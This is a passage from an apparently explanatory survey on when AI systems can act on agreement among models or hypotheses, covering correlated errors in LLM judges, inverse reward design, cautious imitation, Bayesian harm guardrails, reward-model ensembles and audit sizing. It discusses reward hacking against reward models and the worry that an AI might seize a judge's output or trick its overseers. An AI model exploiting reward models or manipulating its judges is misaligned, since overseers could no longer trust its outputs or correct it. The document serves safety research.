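Now suppose every model gets the same 5% of the questions wrong. On the rest, each model errs independently 5.3% of the time, so its overall accuracy is still 90%. All ten are right on 55% of questions and wrong on 5%, so the odds that a unanimous answer is right fall to about 11 to 1. A single model's answer has odds of 9 to 1, so agreement from the other nine adds very little.

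| Models that all agree | Odds of being right if errors are independent | Odds if 5% of questions fool every model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 2 | 81 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 5 | 59,049 to 1 | 14 to 1 |
| 10 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| 20 | 12 billion billion to 1 | 6 to 1 |

When models share errors, a unanimous answer from 20 of them is weaker evidence than one model's answer. As the group grows, the models are less likely to all be right on an ordinary question, but they still all give the same wrong answer on questions where they share an error. These wrong answers therefore make up a growing fraction of the unanimous ones.

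A formula from survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish, expresses the loss as a number of independent votes. For *k* models whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of φ,

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

In the example, φ is about 0.47, so ten models are equivalent to about 1.9 independent votes. Adding more models can't raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.1.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine language models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 sentence pairs with the majority label from 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth 2.2 independent votes. Asking them to reason step by step lowered this to 1.9 votes.

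The nine models gave a unanimous answer on 319 sentence pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Some pairs were ambiguous, so a model could reasonably disagree with most people. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

Pairwise correlations also don't always show how often all the models in a group are wrong together. The next table shows which models are wrong on each of four questions, for two groups of three models.

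| Question | Wrong in group A | Wrong in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | models 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | models 1 and 2 | model 1 |
| 3 | models 1 and 3 | model 2 |
| 4 | models 2 and 3 | model 3 |

In both groups, each model is wrong twice and each pair is wrong together once, so the pairwise correlations are the same. But the models in group A are never all wrong on the same question, while those in group B are all wrong on one question in four.

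Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a similar effect among 67 models from 21 providers. On 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, every model failed. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations between the models predicted only 2.3%. Both the count and the gap are uncertain with so few cases. Models that all fail an open-ended problem can give different wrong answers, so the 5.2% is not a rate of unanimous error.

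Repeated answers from one model are even weaker evidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 answers from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, with each set answering a single graduate-level science question. In 77% of the sets, at least 80% of the answers were the same, and the most common answer was wrong in 48% of those sets. Sampling a model repeatedly shows how much its answers vary, but doesn't reveal a mistake that it makes consistently.

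### Reducing and detecting shared errors

A natural remedy is to combine models from different companies, but the gain may be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why with a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

shared false acceptance = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that the two models accept, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. A more diverse pair lowers the second term, but the first term rises if the new model is less accurate.

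Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on five data sets. They read each model's verdict with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared false acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but shared false acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

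Kohli's results support this. The three most correlated pairs of models all came from different companies, and keeping only the best model from each family lowered the panel's effective number of votes to 1.9. Diversity can still help when the models are equally good. In Chen's tests, a group with less correlated errors beat a group of the same quality with more correlated errors.

Majority voting is not a reliable fix either. On the Colombian law questions, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting does not identify which one.

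Researchers can detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues present each model with two claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one. The fraction of claim pairs for which this happens is therefore a minimum for how often both models accept the same false claim.

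This check misses models that consistently accept the wrong claim. If both models wrongly accept "larger" and reject "smaller", their answers look just like confident, correct ones. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared false acceptances in the models' text answers, depending on the data set. So a low contradiction rate doesn't prove that agreement is trustworthy. The guarantee also fails if a badly constructed pair contains two true claims.

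With some labelled examples, a designer can also train a detector to find claims that two models wrongly accept. Gorbett and colleagues' detector averaged an AUROC of 0.82 on data like its training examples. A probe trained to recognize true claims did better, at 0.90, which suggests that a more accurate truth probe is more useful than a special detector of shared errors. The detector's AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.66 on data sets it had not trained on, so it helps least on unfamiliar inputs.

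## Agreement about actions and the effect of search

When hypotheses that differ about facts or values support the same action, a system can take it without asking anyone which hypothesis is true. But a system that searches for an action also chooses its own inputs, and a search for high scores favours options whose scores are too high under every hypothesis.

### Different values, same action

A delivery robot has to carry a parcel from a gate to a front door. It doesn't know how much the owner cares about the lawn, so it considers two reward hypotheses, each of which gives every action a value. (The path is narrow, so even there the wheels touch a little grass.)

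| Action | Value if the lawn matters a little | Value if the lawn matters a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Take the path | 10 | 6 |
| Cross the lawn | 8 | −20 |
| Wait at the gate | 0 | 0 |

The two hypotheses assign different values to taking the path, but both rank it first, so the robot can take it without resolving the difference.

Hypotheses can agree about an action in at least three ways:

- *Agreement on the best action* means that every hypothesis ranks the same action first.
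- *Agreement on acceptability* means that every hypothesis gives the action at least some minimum value, such as the value of a safe default.
- *Agreement on harmlessness* means that every hypothesis puts the action's probability of causing harm below a set limit.

Suppose the robot notices a diagonal shortcut over the lawn, worth 12 under the first hypothesis and −20 under the second. The two hypotheses now disagree about the best action. The path is still acceptable, because it is worth more than waiting under both. Waiting is harmless under both, but it delivers no parcel.

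The hypotheses can also agree that an action is best even though it may be harmful. If the path is blocked, there is no shortcut, and the parcel contains urgent medicine, waiting might be worth −30 under both hypotheses. Both would then rank crossing the lawn first, although one of them counts it as serious damage.

Unlike the status of a label, the status of an action depends on the available options as well as the hypothesis set. The shortcut made the hypotheses disagree about the best action without any new evidence about the owner. Acceptability also depends on a reference point. Adding 100 to every value in one column leaves the ranking unchanged, but it makes all the actions in that column look acceptable if the minimum acceptable value stays at 0.

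### Treating a reward function as evidence

Designers often tell a robot what to do by writing a reward function, which scores outcomes. They write it with certain situations in mind, and in other situations its scores may be arbitrary. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a robot treat the written function, called the *proxy*, as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that designers tend to choose proxies that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

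P(proxy | *w*) ∝ exp(β *w*·φ)

Here *w* lists the true reward's weights on features such as dirt and grass, φ is the average amount of each feature in the behaviour that the proxy produces during training, and β measures how skilled the designer is. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each *w*.

In their main example, a designer trains a robot on maps of dirt and grass, and the robot later meets lava. Suppose the target has a reward of 20 and each dirt cell has a reward of −1. The training maps contained no lava, so the designer would have chosen the same proxy whether a lava cell was truly worth −10, 0 or 10. The direct route crosses four dirt cells and one lava cell, and the detour crosses nine dirt cells.

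| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth 10 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6 | 16 | 26 | 6 |
| Detour | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

A robot that takes the proxy reward literally drives straight through the lava, because the proxy gives lava no penalty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot takes the detour, because that route has the best worst case. It would make the same choice if the strange cell were a pot of gold worth 10, a limitation they acknowledge. They expect that follow-up questions to the designer will be needed. The robot avoids a new feature only if some plausible reward gives that feature weight, so it can ignore novelty that is irrelevant under every reward hypothesis.

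In the tests, lava covered 5% of each new map, and a robot using the method entered it less often than one that followed the proxy literally. In one version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed during training, but on the new maps one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. Rewards based on either sensor fitted the training maps equally well, so the robot headed for a cell that both sensors identified as the target. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier often labelled at least one lava cell as the target, which misled the literal robot. The new method had trouble because it had to find a linear reward that matched behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, and those labels are not a linear function of the raw observations.

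These results are experimental and don't guarantee a limit on harm. The method needs a prior that gives weight to the true reward or a good approximation, and the experiments used only rewards that are weighted sums of features. Worst-case planning also has the reference-point problem. If a designer describes one action with all its features at zero, that action has a value of 0 under every hypothesis, and the robot will choose it unless the alternative has a positive value under every hypothesis. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points. Measuring rewards relative to typical behaviour in training worked best, possibly because their test maps resembled the training maps.

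Later work kept the basic model. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the designer picks a proxy from a set of options, and the system needs only a workable method of approximate Bayesian inference over the true rewards. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to plan cautiously with the inferred distribution over rewards, including taking the worst case separately for each state or once for a whole route.

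### Imitating a person and asking when models differ

A system can also avoid reward functions and predict what a trusted person would do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, studied an imitator that can hand any decision back to the demonstrator. Each hypothesis is a model of the demonstrator that gives a probability to every action, since people don't always act the same way. At each step, the imitator does the following:

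1. It ranks the models by their probability given the demonstrator's actions so far. It keeps a model if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it.
2. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept model gives it.
3. It uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator to choose.

For example, if four models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02 and α is 0.1, the imitator keeps the first two. The third falls just short, because 0.08 is less than 0.1 × 0.98. Suppose the two kept models make these predictions about a driver:

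| | Brake | Swerve | Speed up | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | |
| Imitator | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |

The imitator never speeds up on its own, because model 1 rules it out. If each model predicted one action with certainty, this procedure would be the unanimity rule applied to actions.

As long as the true model is among those kept, the imitator's own probability of taking an action never exceeds the demonstrator's. Cohen and colleagues proved that the true model is kept at every step with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, where *w* is its prior probability. If *w* is 1 in 1,000 and α is 1 in 100,000, this probability is at least 99%.

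They also proved that requests become rarer. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and there are *A* actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most *A*α⁻³(24/*w* + 12). This bound is finite, so θ must shrink towards zero, though the imitator may never stop asking. With two actions and the numbers above, the bound is about 5 × 10¹⁹, which is too large to be useful in practice.

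In a small simulation, the imitator did much better than the bound suggests. It chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with 531,441 possible models of the human agent. Over 32,768 steps, of which about 12,300 involved a client, it asked the human agent an average of 487 times. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

Cohen and colleagues' main safety result is that any event that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator always in charge is also unlikely with the imitator, provided that the true model is always kept and the world responds to actions in the same way whoever chooses them. The bound on the event's probability with the imitator falls much more slowly than its probability with the demonstrator. Unlike earlier theory, the result doesn't require an environment that restarts after each mistake. But the hypothesis set must contain the demonstrator's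 exact policy, and α must be small enough for that policy's prior, which designers would have to estimate.

The idea of keeping several plausible models and acting on the most cautious one came from an earlier reward-seeking agent with a human mentor, described in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). That agent consults its mentor less and less over time. There is an informal argument that it could outperform some mentors, which a pure imitator is not designed to do.

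*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies the imitator to reward-seeking agents. Developers often train such an agent with a penalty for departing from a trusted policy, measured by *KL divergence*. Suppose the trusted policy is an equal average of the two driving models. Speeding up then has a probability of 0.15, and an agent that always speeds up incurs a penalty of −ln 0.15, or about 1.9 units, which a large reward could outweigh. If the trusted policy instead gives each action the lower of the two models' probabilities, speeding up has probability 0 and the penalty is infinite. The paper summarizes this cautious version as "Don't do anything I might never do". It requires that the agent be allowed to take no action.

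### Blocking actions that a plausible theory predicts are harmful

A guardrail checks actions that another system proposes. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) introduces its guardrail with the example of a committee in which each member holds a theory that fits the data and one unknown member is right. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority, but the true probability of harm can't exceed the committee's highest estimate.

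Real theories differ in plausibility, so Bengio and colleagues give two ways to ignore far-fetched ones. The first picks the theory whose probability times predicted harm is largest and uses that theory's harm estimate. The second keeps only the theories that pass the α test used for the imitator and takes the highest harm estimate among them. The next table shows three theories about one proposed action.

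| Theory | Probability of the theory | Harm it predicts | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1% | 0.009 |
| B | 0.08 | 30% | 0.024 |
| C | 0.02 | 90% | 0.018 |

The average harm estimate is 5.1%, so a guardrail that averages and allows up to 10% will allow the action. The first method selects theory B and blocks the action. The second method's result depends on α. With α = 0.1, it keeps only theory A and allows the action. With α = 0.05, it adds B and the estimate rises to 30%. With α = 0.01, it also adds C and the estimate rises to 90%.

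Both methods have guarantees if the true theory has nonzero prior probability. The first also requires the data to be independent draws from a fixed source. After enough draws, the true probability of harm is no higher than the estimate, but the theorem doesn't give the number needed. The second allows data that depend on earlier actions. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never below the true probability of harm for any action.

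Bengio and colleagues tested both in a game with ten actions and 1,024 possible sets of reward weights. A device exploded if a reward was too high, so the highest-reward actions were also the most dangerous. The second guardrail blocked almost everything when α was close to 0, but when α was close to 1 it blocked few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as averaging. For 95% confidence, the proof would require an α below about 0.00005, which is at the very cautious end of the range.

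Limiting the risk of each action also doesn't cap the total risk. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of a fatal explosion, has a 93% chance of dying.

The second method can also help prevent tampering with the records of harm. "Harm occurred" and "the system recorded harm" are different hypotheses, but they predict the same data while the recording works. With a small enough α, the guardrail probably keeps both. If the "harm occurred" hypothesis counts this tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt, even though no past data could have separated the two hypotheses.

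*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a more ambitious version, in which a non-agentic "Scientist AI" acts as a guardrail by estimating the probability that another AI's action will cause harm. When a policy has several interpretations and some suggest harm, the guardrail can identify the safest option. It can also reject questions with almost impossible premises, for which its conditional estimates may be unreliable.

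In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), the guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold amount compared with withholding it. If the probability of harm is 1% without the answer and 2% with it, the log-odds rise by about 0.70. The theorems bound the probability that training produces a predictor that, even with the guardrail, raises the risk beyond a separate limit for the whole deployment. Cases where withholding an answer is dangerous need a separate analysis.

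### Why search needs more caution

These methods check an action the same way regardless of how it was found. Suppose all the hypotheses overrate the same one in every 1,000 candidate actions. If candidates arrive at random, the system will wrongly approve about one in 1,000. If the system instead generates many candidates and picks the one with the highest score, it is much more likely to pick an overrated one.

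| Candidates searched | Chance that at least one is overrated by every hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The search will also tend to choose the overrated candidate, because overrating raises its score. If ordinary candidates score between 3 and 7 and the overrated one scores 9, the search picks the overrated one whenever it is among the options. The hypotheses are as accurate as they were before the search, and they still agree.

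Search can't cause this kind of error if the hypothesis set contains the true rule and all the training labels are correct, because the true rule then stays consistent with the data and doesn't overrate any action. The error can occur when the true rule is missing, or when the system uses only a few hypotheses that share errors, as with trained networks.

Such errors are often largest at extreme solutions. In the earlier example with four training points, every linear classifier that fits the data gives a higher score to points farther right on the horizontal axis. A search along that axis from −1,000 to 1,000 therefore ends at (1000, 0), which all the classifiers label positive. If the true rule is the earlier one that accepts only *x* between 0 and 5, that label is wrong. Inputs that don't come from a search may seldom have an *x* above 5, but this search selects the largest *x* in its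 range.

Arbital calls the general problem *edge instantiation*. Its standard example is an early proposal to train an AI on smiling faces as examples of good outcomes. The simplest rule that fits those examples might also count microscopic smiley faces as good, and a powerful system could make far more of those than real smiles. The tiny screwdrivers described earlier are similar.

### Optimizing against several reward models

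Researchers have tested this effect most directly on language models. A *reward model* is a network trained on people's choices between responses to predict which responses people will prefer. Developers use its scores to select the best of *n* responses, or as the reward in reinforcement learning. With enough optimization, the score keeps rising while true quality falls, a problem called *overoptimization* or *reward hacking*.

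One remedy is to score each response with several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. The next table applies them to three invented responses, using 0.5 times the variance for the third method.

| Response | Scores from three models | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance | True quality |
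|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Fools one model | 15, 3, 3 | 7 | 3 | −9 | 3 |
| Fools all three | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2 |

The two cautious rules reject the response that one model overrates, while averaging ranks it above the good answer. All three rules select the response that every model overrates.

Coste and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained five smaller ones on its preferences. When they selected the best of up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles improved final quality by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization in either case, but averaging did when some labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty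 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered quality.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using preferences from real people. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five separately pretrained networks. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data but diverged on optimized responses. Given 16 responses, two models with different pretraining scored different ones highest more than half the time.

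On a summarization task, responses chosen by a single reward model beat the original system's responses 85.3% of the time on average. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately. A larger reward model judged the responses. It was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the ensemble's errors.

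Reinforcement learning still exploited errors that every member of the ensembles shared. Lists made up about 8% of the responses in one preference data set, but about half of the system's responses after training against an ensemble. Summaries optimized for quality doubled in length, while those optimized for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization moves responses from cases where reward models differ to cases where they all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. A disagreement penalty may contribute to this, since it rewards responses on which the models agree.

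*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) considers reward models drawn independently from the same training process. As the number of models *n* grows, the result of optimizing their average approaches the result of optimizing the process's average reward model. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so going from 5 models to 500 cuts it by a factor of about ten. If the process is biased, adding models only brings the system closer to the biased target.

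Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, included the amount of search. Suppose *J* judges have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, and a system picks the best of *K* responses by their average score. If the errors have no heavier tails than a bell curve with the same variance, and the judges have no constant bias, the chosen response's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

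The expression is √(2*v* ln *K*), where *v* is σ² divided by the effective number of votes for *J* judges. Kish's formula, with ρ in place of φ, gives that effective number.

With four judges, σ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and 1,000 responses, the limit is 2.9. Using infinitely many judges would lower it only to 2.6. Searching a million responses with four judges would raise it to 4.2. The bound also covers a search that learns from earlier scores, but only if the errors still meet the same assumptions after each step, which is hard to ensure when the search targets errors.

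They also proved that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal a shared error. If four judges all give a response 8, its quality may be 8, or it may be 5 with each judge 3 points too high. The scores are identical in both cases, so detecting the error requires outside evidence or further assumptions. One outside check with its own random errors isn't enough to measure the shared error, because the check's errors look like mistakes common to all the judges. Two outside checks with independent errors, such as an exact answer checker and a separate judge, can be enough.

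Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 answers from a very weak model for each of a set of school mathematics problems. Averaging the five judges' ratings led to less overrating of the chosen answers than relying on a single judge, and it raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points. Even so, this method chose a correct answer on only 10% of the test problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among the 32. None of the cautious or weighted rules did clearly better than the plain average.

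Another approach penalizes unusual responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that a reward model may be accurate on typical responses, while a large search mostly selects atypical ones. It subtracts a penalty meant to be small for typical responses and large for others. Like a novelty detector, the penalty can apply even when every reward model makes the same mistake, but it can also count against good responses that are unusual.

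### The most probable burrito

Before running these experiments, researchers discussed whether considering many hypotheses is enough to make a search safe. In Arbital's *burrito problem*, an AI sees five burritos and five other objects, then must make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. Yudkowsky suggested *conservatism*, which means learning a simple but narrow rule, as in the screwdriver example. Designers would then not need a counterexample for every poison, because none of the original burritos was poisonous. The AI would also prefer familiar methods, such as buying ingredients and cooking them, and could flag any unusual step for a person to check.

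In a comment on this proposal, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) suggested starting from a probability distribution over what "burrito" means. The AI would make the object most likely to be a burrito, instead of the most burrito-like object under a single rule.

Yudkowsky doubted that this was the same as conservatism. If the negative examples include stale burritos, the AI might avoid staleness so thoroughly that it produces something far fresher than any real burrito. A hypothesis that rules out excessive freshness would prevent this, but the AI might not have one.

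Suppose the AI assigns 70% probability to the rule "fresh" and 30% to "fresh, but no fresher than usual". An ordinary burrito satisfies both rules, so it has a 100% probability of being a burrito, while an unnaturally fresh one has 70%. Christiano's method therefore makes the ordinary one. Without the second rule, both objects get 100%, and the method could make either. If the remaining rule gives probabilities that rise with freshness, say 98% for the ordinary burrito and 99.9% for the extreme one, the method makes the extreme one.

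Yudkowsky also worried that an AI with a model of human judgement might make a strange object whose appearance tricks people into feeling certain it is a burrito. He accepted that considering enough hypotheses might amount to conservatism in practice, but thought that building conservatism in directly might be easier for systems not far above human ability.

In a second comment, Christiano (2016) separated two problems. One is getting the AI to extend the concept of a burrito to new cases as people intend, which Christiano considered hopeless. In the other, a burrito is whatever a working judge would accept, given enough time. An AI rewarded by that judge has a reason to learn which things are definitely burritos and make only those, so designers may not need to add conservatism separately. Yudkowsky asked whether the AI could seize control of the judge's output or use a poison that the judge's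 makers didn't know about.

Christiano replied that much depends on how capable the judge must be. A judge that has to be only modestly more capable than the AI can be practical to run. If it checks 1% of burritos, it can use 50 times as many resources on each one as the AI did and still use only half as many overall. Christiano thought a modest gap was the more likely case but was not certain. Asking the judge for a verdict would not be enough, and Christiano called finding a strategy that lets the judge succeed the biggest open problem for the approach.

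## Deciding when to act on agreement

Models that share errors can all agree on a wrong answer, so agreement is evidence for an answer but rarely a guarantee. Whether a system should act on that evidence depends on how often agreed answers are wrong, how much damage a wrong answer does, and how burdensome it is to ask a person.

### Weighing an error against a question

A system should act on a settled input if

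(error rate on settled inputs of this kind) × (cost of an error) < (cost of asking).

If an error is 200 times as bad as asking a question, acting without asking is justified only when the error rate is below 1/200, or 0.5%. If an error is only five times as bad, as it might be for a program that sorts holiday photographs, the rate only has to be below 20%.

This rule assumes the person always answers correctly. If the person would be wrong in 0.3% of cases, asking doesn't avoid those errors, so the limit rises from 0.5% to 0.8%.

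The system should consider the error rate for each kind of input separately, because an average can hide a group with a high error rate. Suppose that, among the inputs on which all hypotheses agree, 95% are photographs with an error rate of 0.1% and 5% are drawings with an error rate of 4%. The overall error rate of about 0.3% is low enough to act on, but the system should defer on the drawings.

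When two language models both accept a claim, the chance that it is false can vary widely between data sets. Gorbett and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair of models, fewer than 3% of the simple factual statements both accepted were false. On three other data sets, the figure ranged from 8% to 37%.

### How many checks are enough

To estimate the error rate, a designer can have people check a random sample of settled answers. If they find no errors in *n* checks, the true rate may still be above zero, with a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/*n*. This bound comes from setting (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance of finding no errors when the true rate is *p*, to 5% and solving for *p*.

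With 300 error-free checks, the bound is about 1%, which is too high for a limit of 0.5%. The designer needs about 600 error-free checks to meet that limit. One error in the sample raises the number of checks needed to about 950, and two errors raise it to about 1,260.

A good system can easily fail this test. With a true error rate of 0.1%, it still has a 45% chance of making at least one error in 600 checks. The designer should plan a larger sample from the start, because adding checks until the result passes makes the bound too optimistic. If an error is a million times worse than asking a question, the designer would need about 3 million error-free checks, so testing alone can rarely justify acting.

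Comparing several rules on the same sample also requires more data, since one of them may pass by luck. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) corrected for this when choosing how confident an image classifier must be before it answers. It required the error bounds for all 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size to hold together with 95% confidence. To meet a 5% error target, a rule must then accept at least 171 checked images, even if it makes no errors on them. With 250 checked images, some scores could not meet the target at any threshold.

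Gogulapati's guarantee applies only if future images come from the same source as the checked ones, which is the condition most in doubt for an unfamiliar input.

### Withholding whole styles

A designer can imitate unfamiliar inputs by withholding an entire style or source from training:

1. Train on every style except one, for example on photographs, paintings and cartoons but not sketches.
2. Run the agreement test on the sketches and keep the settled ones.
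3. Compare their settled answers with the correct labels, separately for sketches with low, medium and high novelty scores.
4. Repeat the procedure with each of the other styles withheld.

A random split of the images would not work because it would put sketches in both training and testing. Separating the results by novelty shows whether settled answers become less reliable farther from the training data. If they do, the system can act on agreement up to a certain novelty score and defer beyond it. Each band of scores needs its own sample of about 600 checks for an error limit of 0.5%.

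Thousands of sketches in the same style provide only one example of a new style. Suppose a designer withholds four styles in turn and the error rate is acceptable on all of them. Even if these styles were independent random draws from all the styles the system will meet, the 95% upper bound on the share of styles that would fail is 53%. The designer would need 59 successful styles to bring that bound down to 5%.

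Styles are rarely drawn at random, and success on them gives little evidence about other kinds of change. A network that handles sketches after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons may have learned to rely on outlines, which would help with another style of drawing but not with a new camera angle or a hospital that stains its slides differently. The test can eliminate the rule "dog except in sketches" but not a rule with an exception for a change that no withheld set contained.

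Even the detectors of shared errors described earlier may not work on new data sets. When Gorbett and colleagues tested them on a data set withheld from training, 67 of the 428 detectors for one type of probe did worse than chance, tending to rank correct claims as more suspicious than false ones. Labels from other data sets were less useful than a simple confidence score that needed no extra labels.

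### Auditing after deployment

Withheld styles represent only the changes a designer thought to test, so people still need to run the random checks described earlier while the system is in use. A second, targeted audit can find more errors for the same effort, but only the random checks give an unbiased error rate. Gorbett and colleagues found that 10% of all jointly accepted claims were false, compared with 23% of the tenth on which the probes were least confident.

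In *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021) analysed random auditing for a learner that receives the correct label only when it defers. The learner keeps every rule it has not yet found to be wrong. It defers at random with probability *p*, and otherwise gives a label that one of the remaining rules supports. These random audits add about *pT* deferrals over *T* inputs. With *N* rules, the number of mistakes is at most on the order of (*N* log *N*)/*p*, so halving the audit rate doubles the limit on mistakes.

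One of the *N* rules defers on every input, so it is never wrong and always survives. The surviving rules therefore never all give the same label, and the learner audits a share of everything it would answer. Without that rule, the learner would stop auditing unanimous answers, which is safe only if some other rule in the set never errs.

Weighing errors against questions can also help set the audit rate, *p*. Suppose a system develops a fault that affects some settled inputs, and the first audited error leads someone to repair it. On average, the system makes about 1/*p* errors before the repair. If one error is as bad as 200 questions, the expected burden over a million settled inputs, measured in questions, is about 1,000,000*p* + 200/*p*. This is lowest when *p* is √(200/1,000,000), or about 1.4%. The system would then ask about 14,000 audit questions and make about 70 errors before the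 repair.

### Predicting accuracy from agreement

Labelling inputs in a new style is expensive, but unlabelled inputs are often plentiful, and researchers can measure how often models agree on them. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that this agreement rate can help estimate how accurate the models are.

Earlier research had shown that, for many changes in data, networks' accuracies on old and new inputs lie close to a straight line:

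Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = *a* × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + *b*

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, which makes the line straighter. Baek and colleagues compared pairs of networks and found that agreement on old and new inputs also follows a line, with nearly the same *a* and *b*. A designer can therefore fit the line to agreement, which needs no labels, and use it to predict accuracy.

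For CIFAR-10.1, the newly collected photographs described earlier, the agreement line predicts that a network with 95% accuracy on the old images will have 88.6% accuracy on the new ones. The line fitted to actual accuracies gives 87.9%. For CIFAR-10.2, another such collection, the two figures are 87.6% and 83.6%, so the agreement line's prediction is about four points too high.

The method fails when the points don't form a line. On Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from different hospitals, neither the accuracy points nor the agreement points formed one. The poor fit for agreement is a useful warning because a designer can observe it without labels. The method's average prediction error on this dataset was 5.5 percentage points, compared with 11.9 for a method based on confidence. The match between the accuracy and agreement lines is an observed regularity of neural networks, and the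 slopes differed for other types of classifier.

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested agreement and nine other predictors on 29 data sets, using 1,444 trained models. They measured how well each predictor ranked the models by accuracy on new data, scoring a perfect ranking as 1 and a reversed one as −1.

| Data set | Change | Rank correlation for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | one of four styles withheld | 0.91 |
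| ImageNet-R | renditions | 0.93 |
| DomainNet | two of six styles withheld | 0.43 |
| CelebA | blond men, rare in training | 0.16 |
| CheXpert | chest X-rays of ill women | −0.53 |
| Camelyon17 | new hospital | −0.64 |

On the last two data sets, the models ranked highest by agreement tended to be the least accurate. Yu and colleagues suggest that misleading associations cause many of the failures on underrepresented groups. In CelebA, for example, most blond people in the training images are women, so networks confidently misclassify blond men. Networks that learn the same association will agree on the wrong answer. When the researchers tested one PACS category at a time, where there was no such association, the rank correlations for agreement stayed between 0.68 and 0.92.

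Even an accurate prediction of a model's accuracy covers all the new inputs, while the rule for when to act depends on the error rate on settled ones. If a model is wrong on a share *e* of all inputs and the system answers a share *c* of them with that model's labels, the error rate on its answers is at most *e*/*c*. With coverage of 80% and a limit of 0.5%, the designer would have to know that *e* is below 0.4%. Predictions that can be off by one to five percentage points are too imprecise for that. They are more useful when errors do little harm, or for deciding to stop acting when predicted accuracy falls.

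### Bounding error with the worst dissenter

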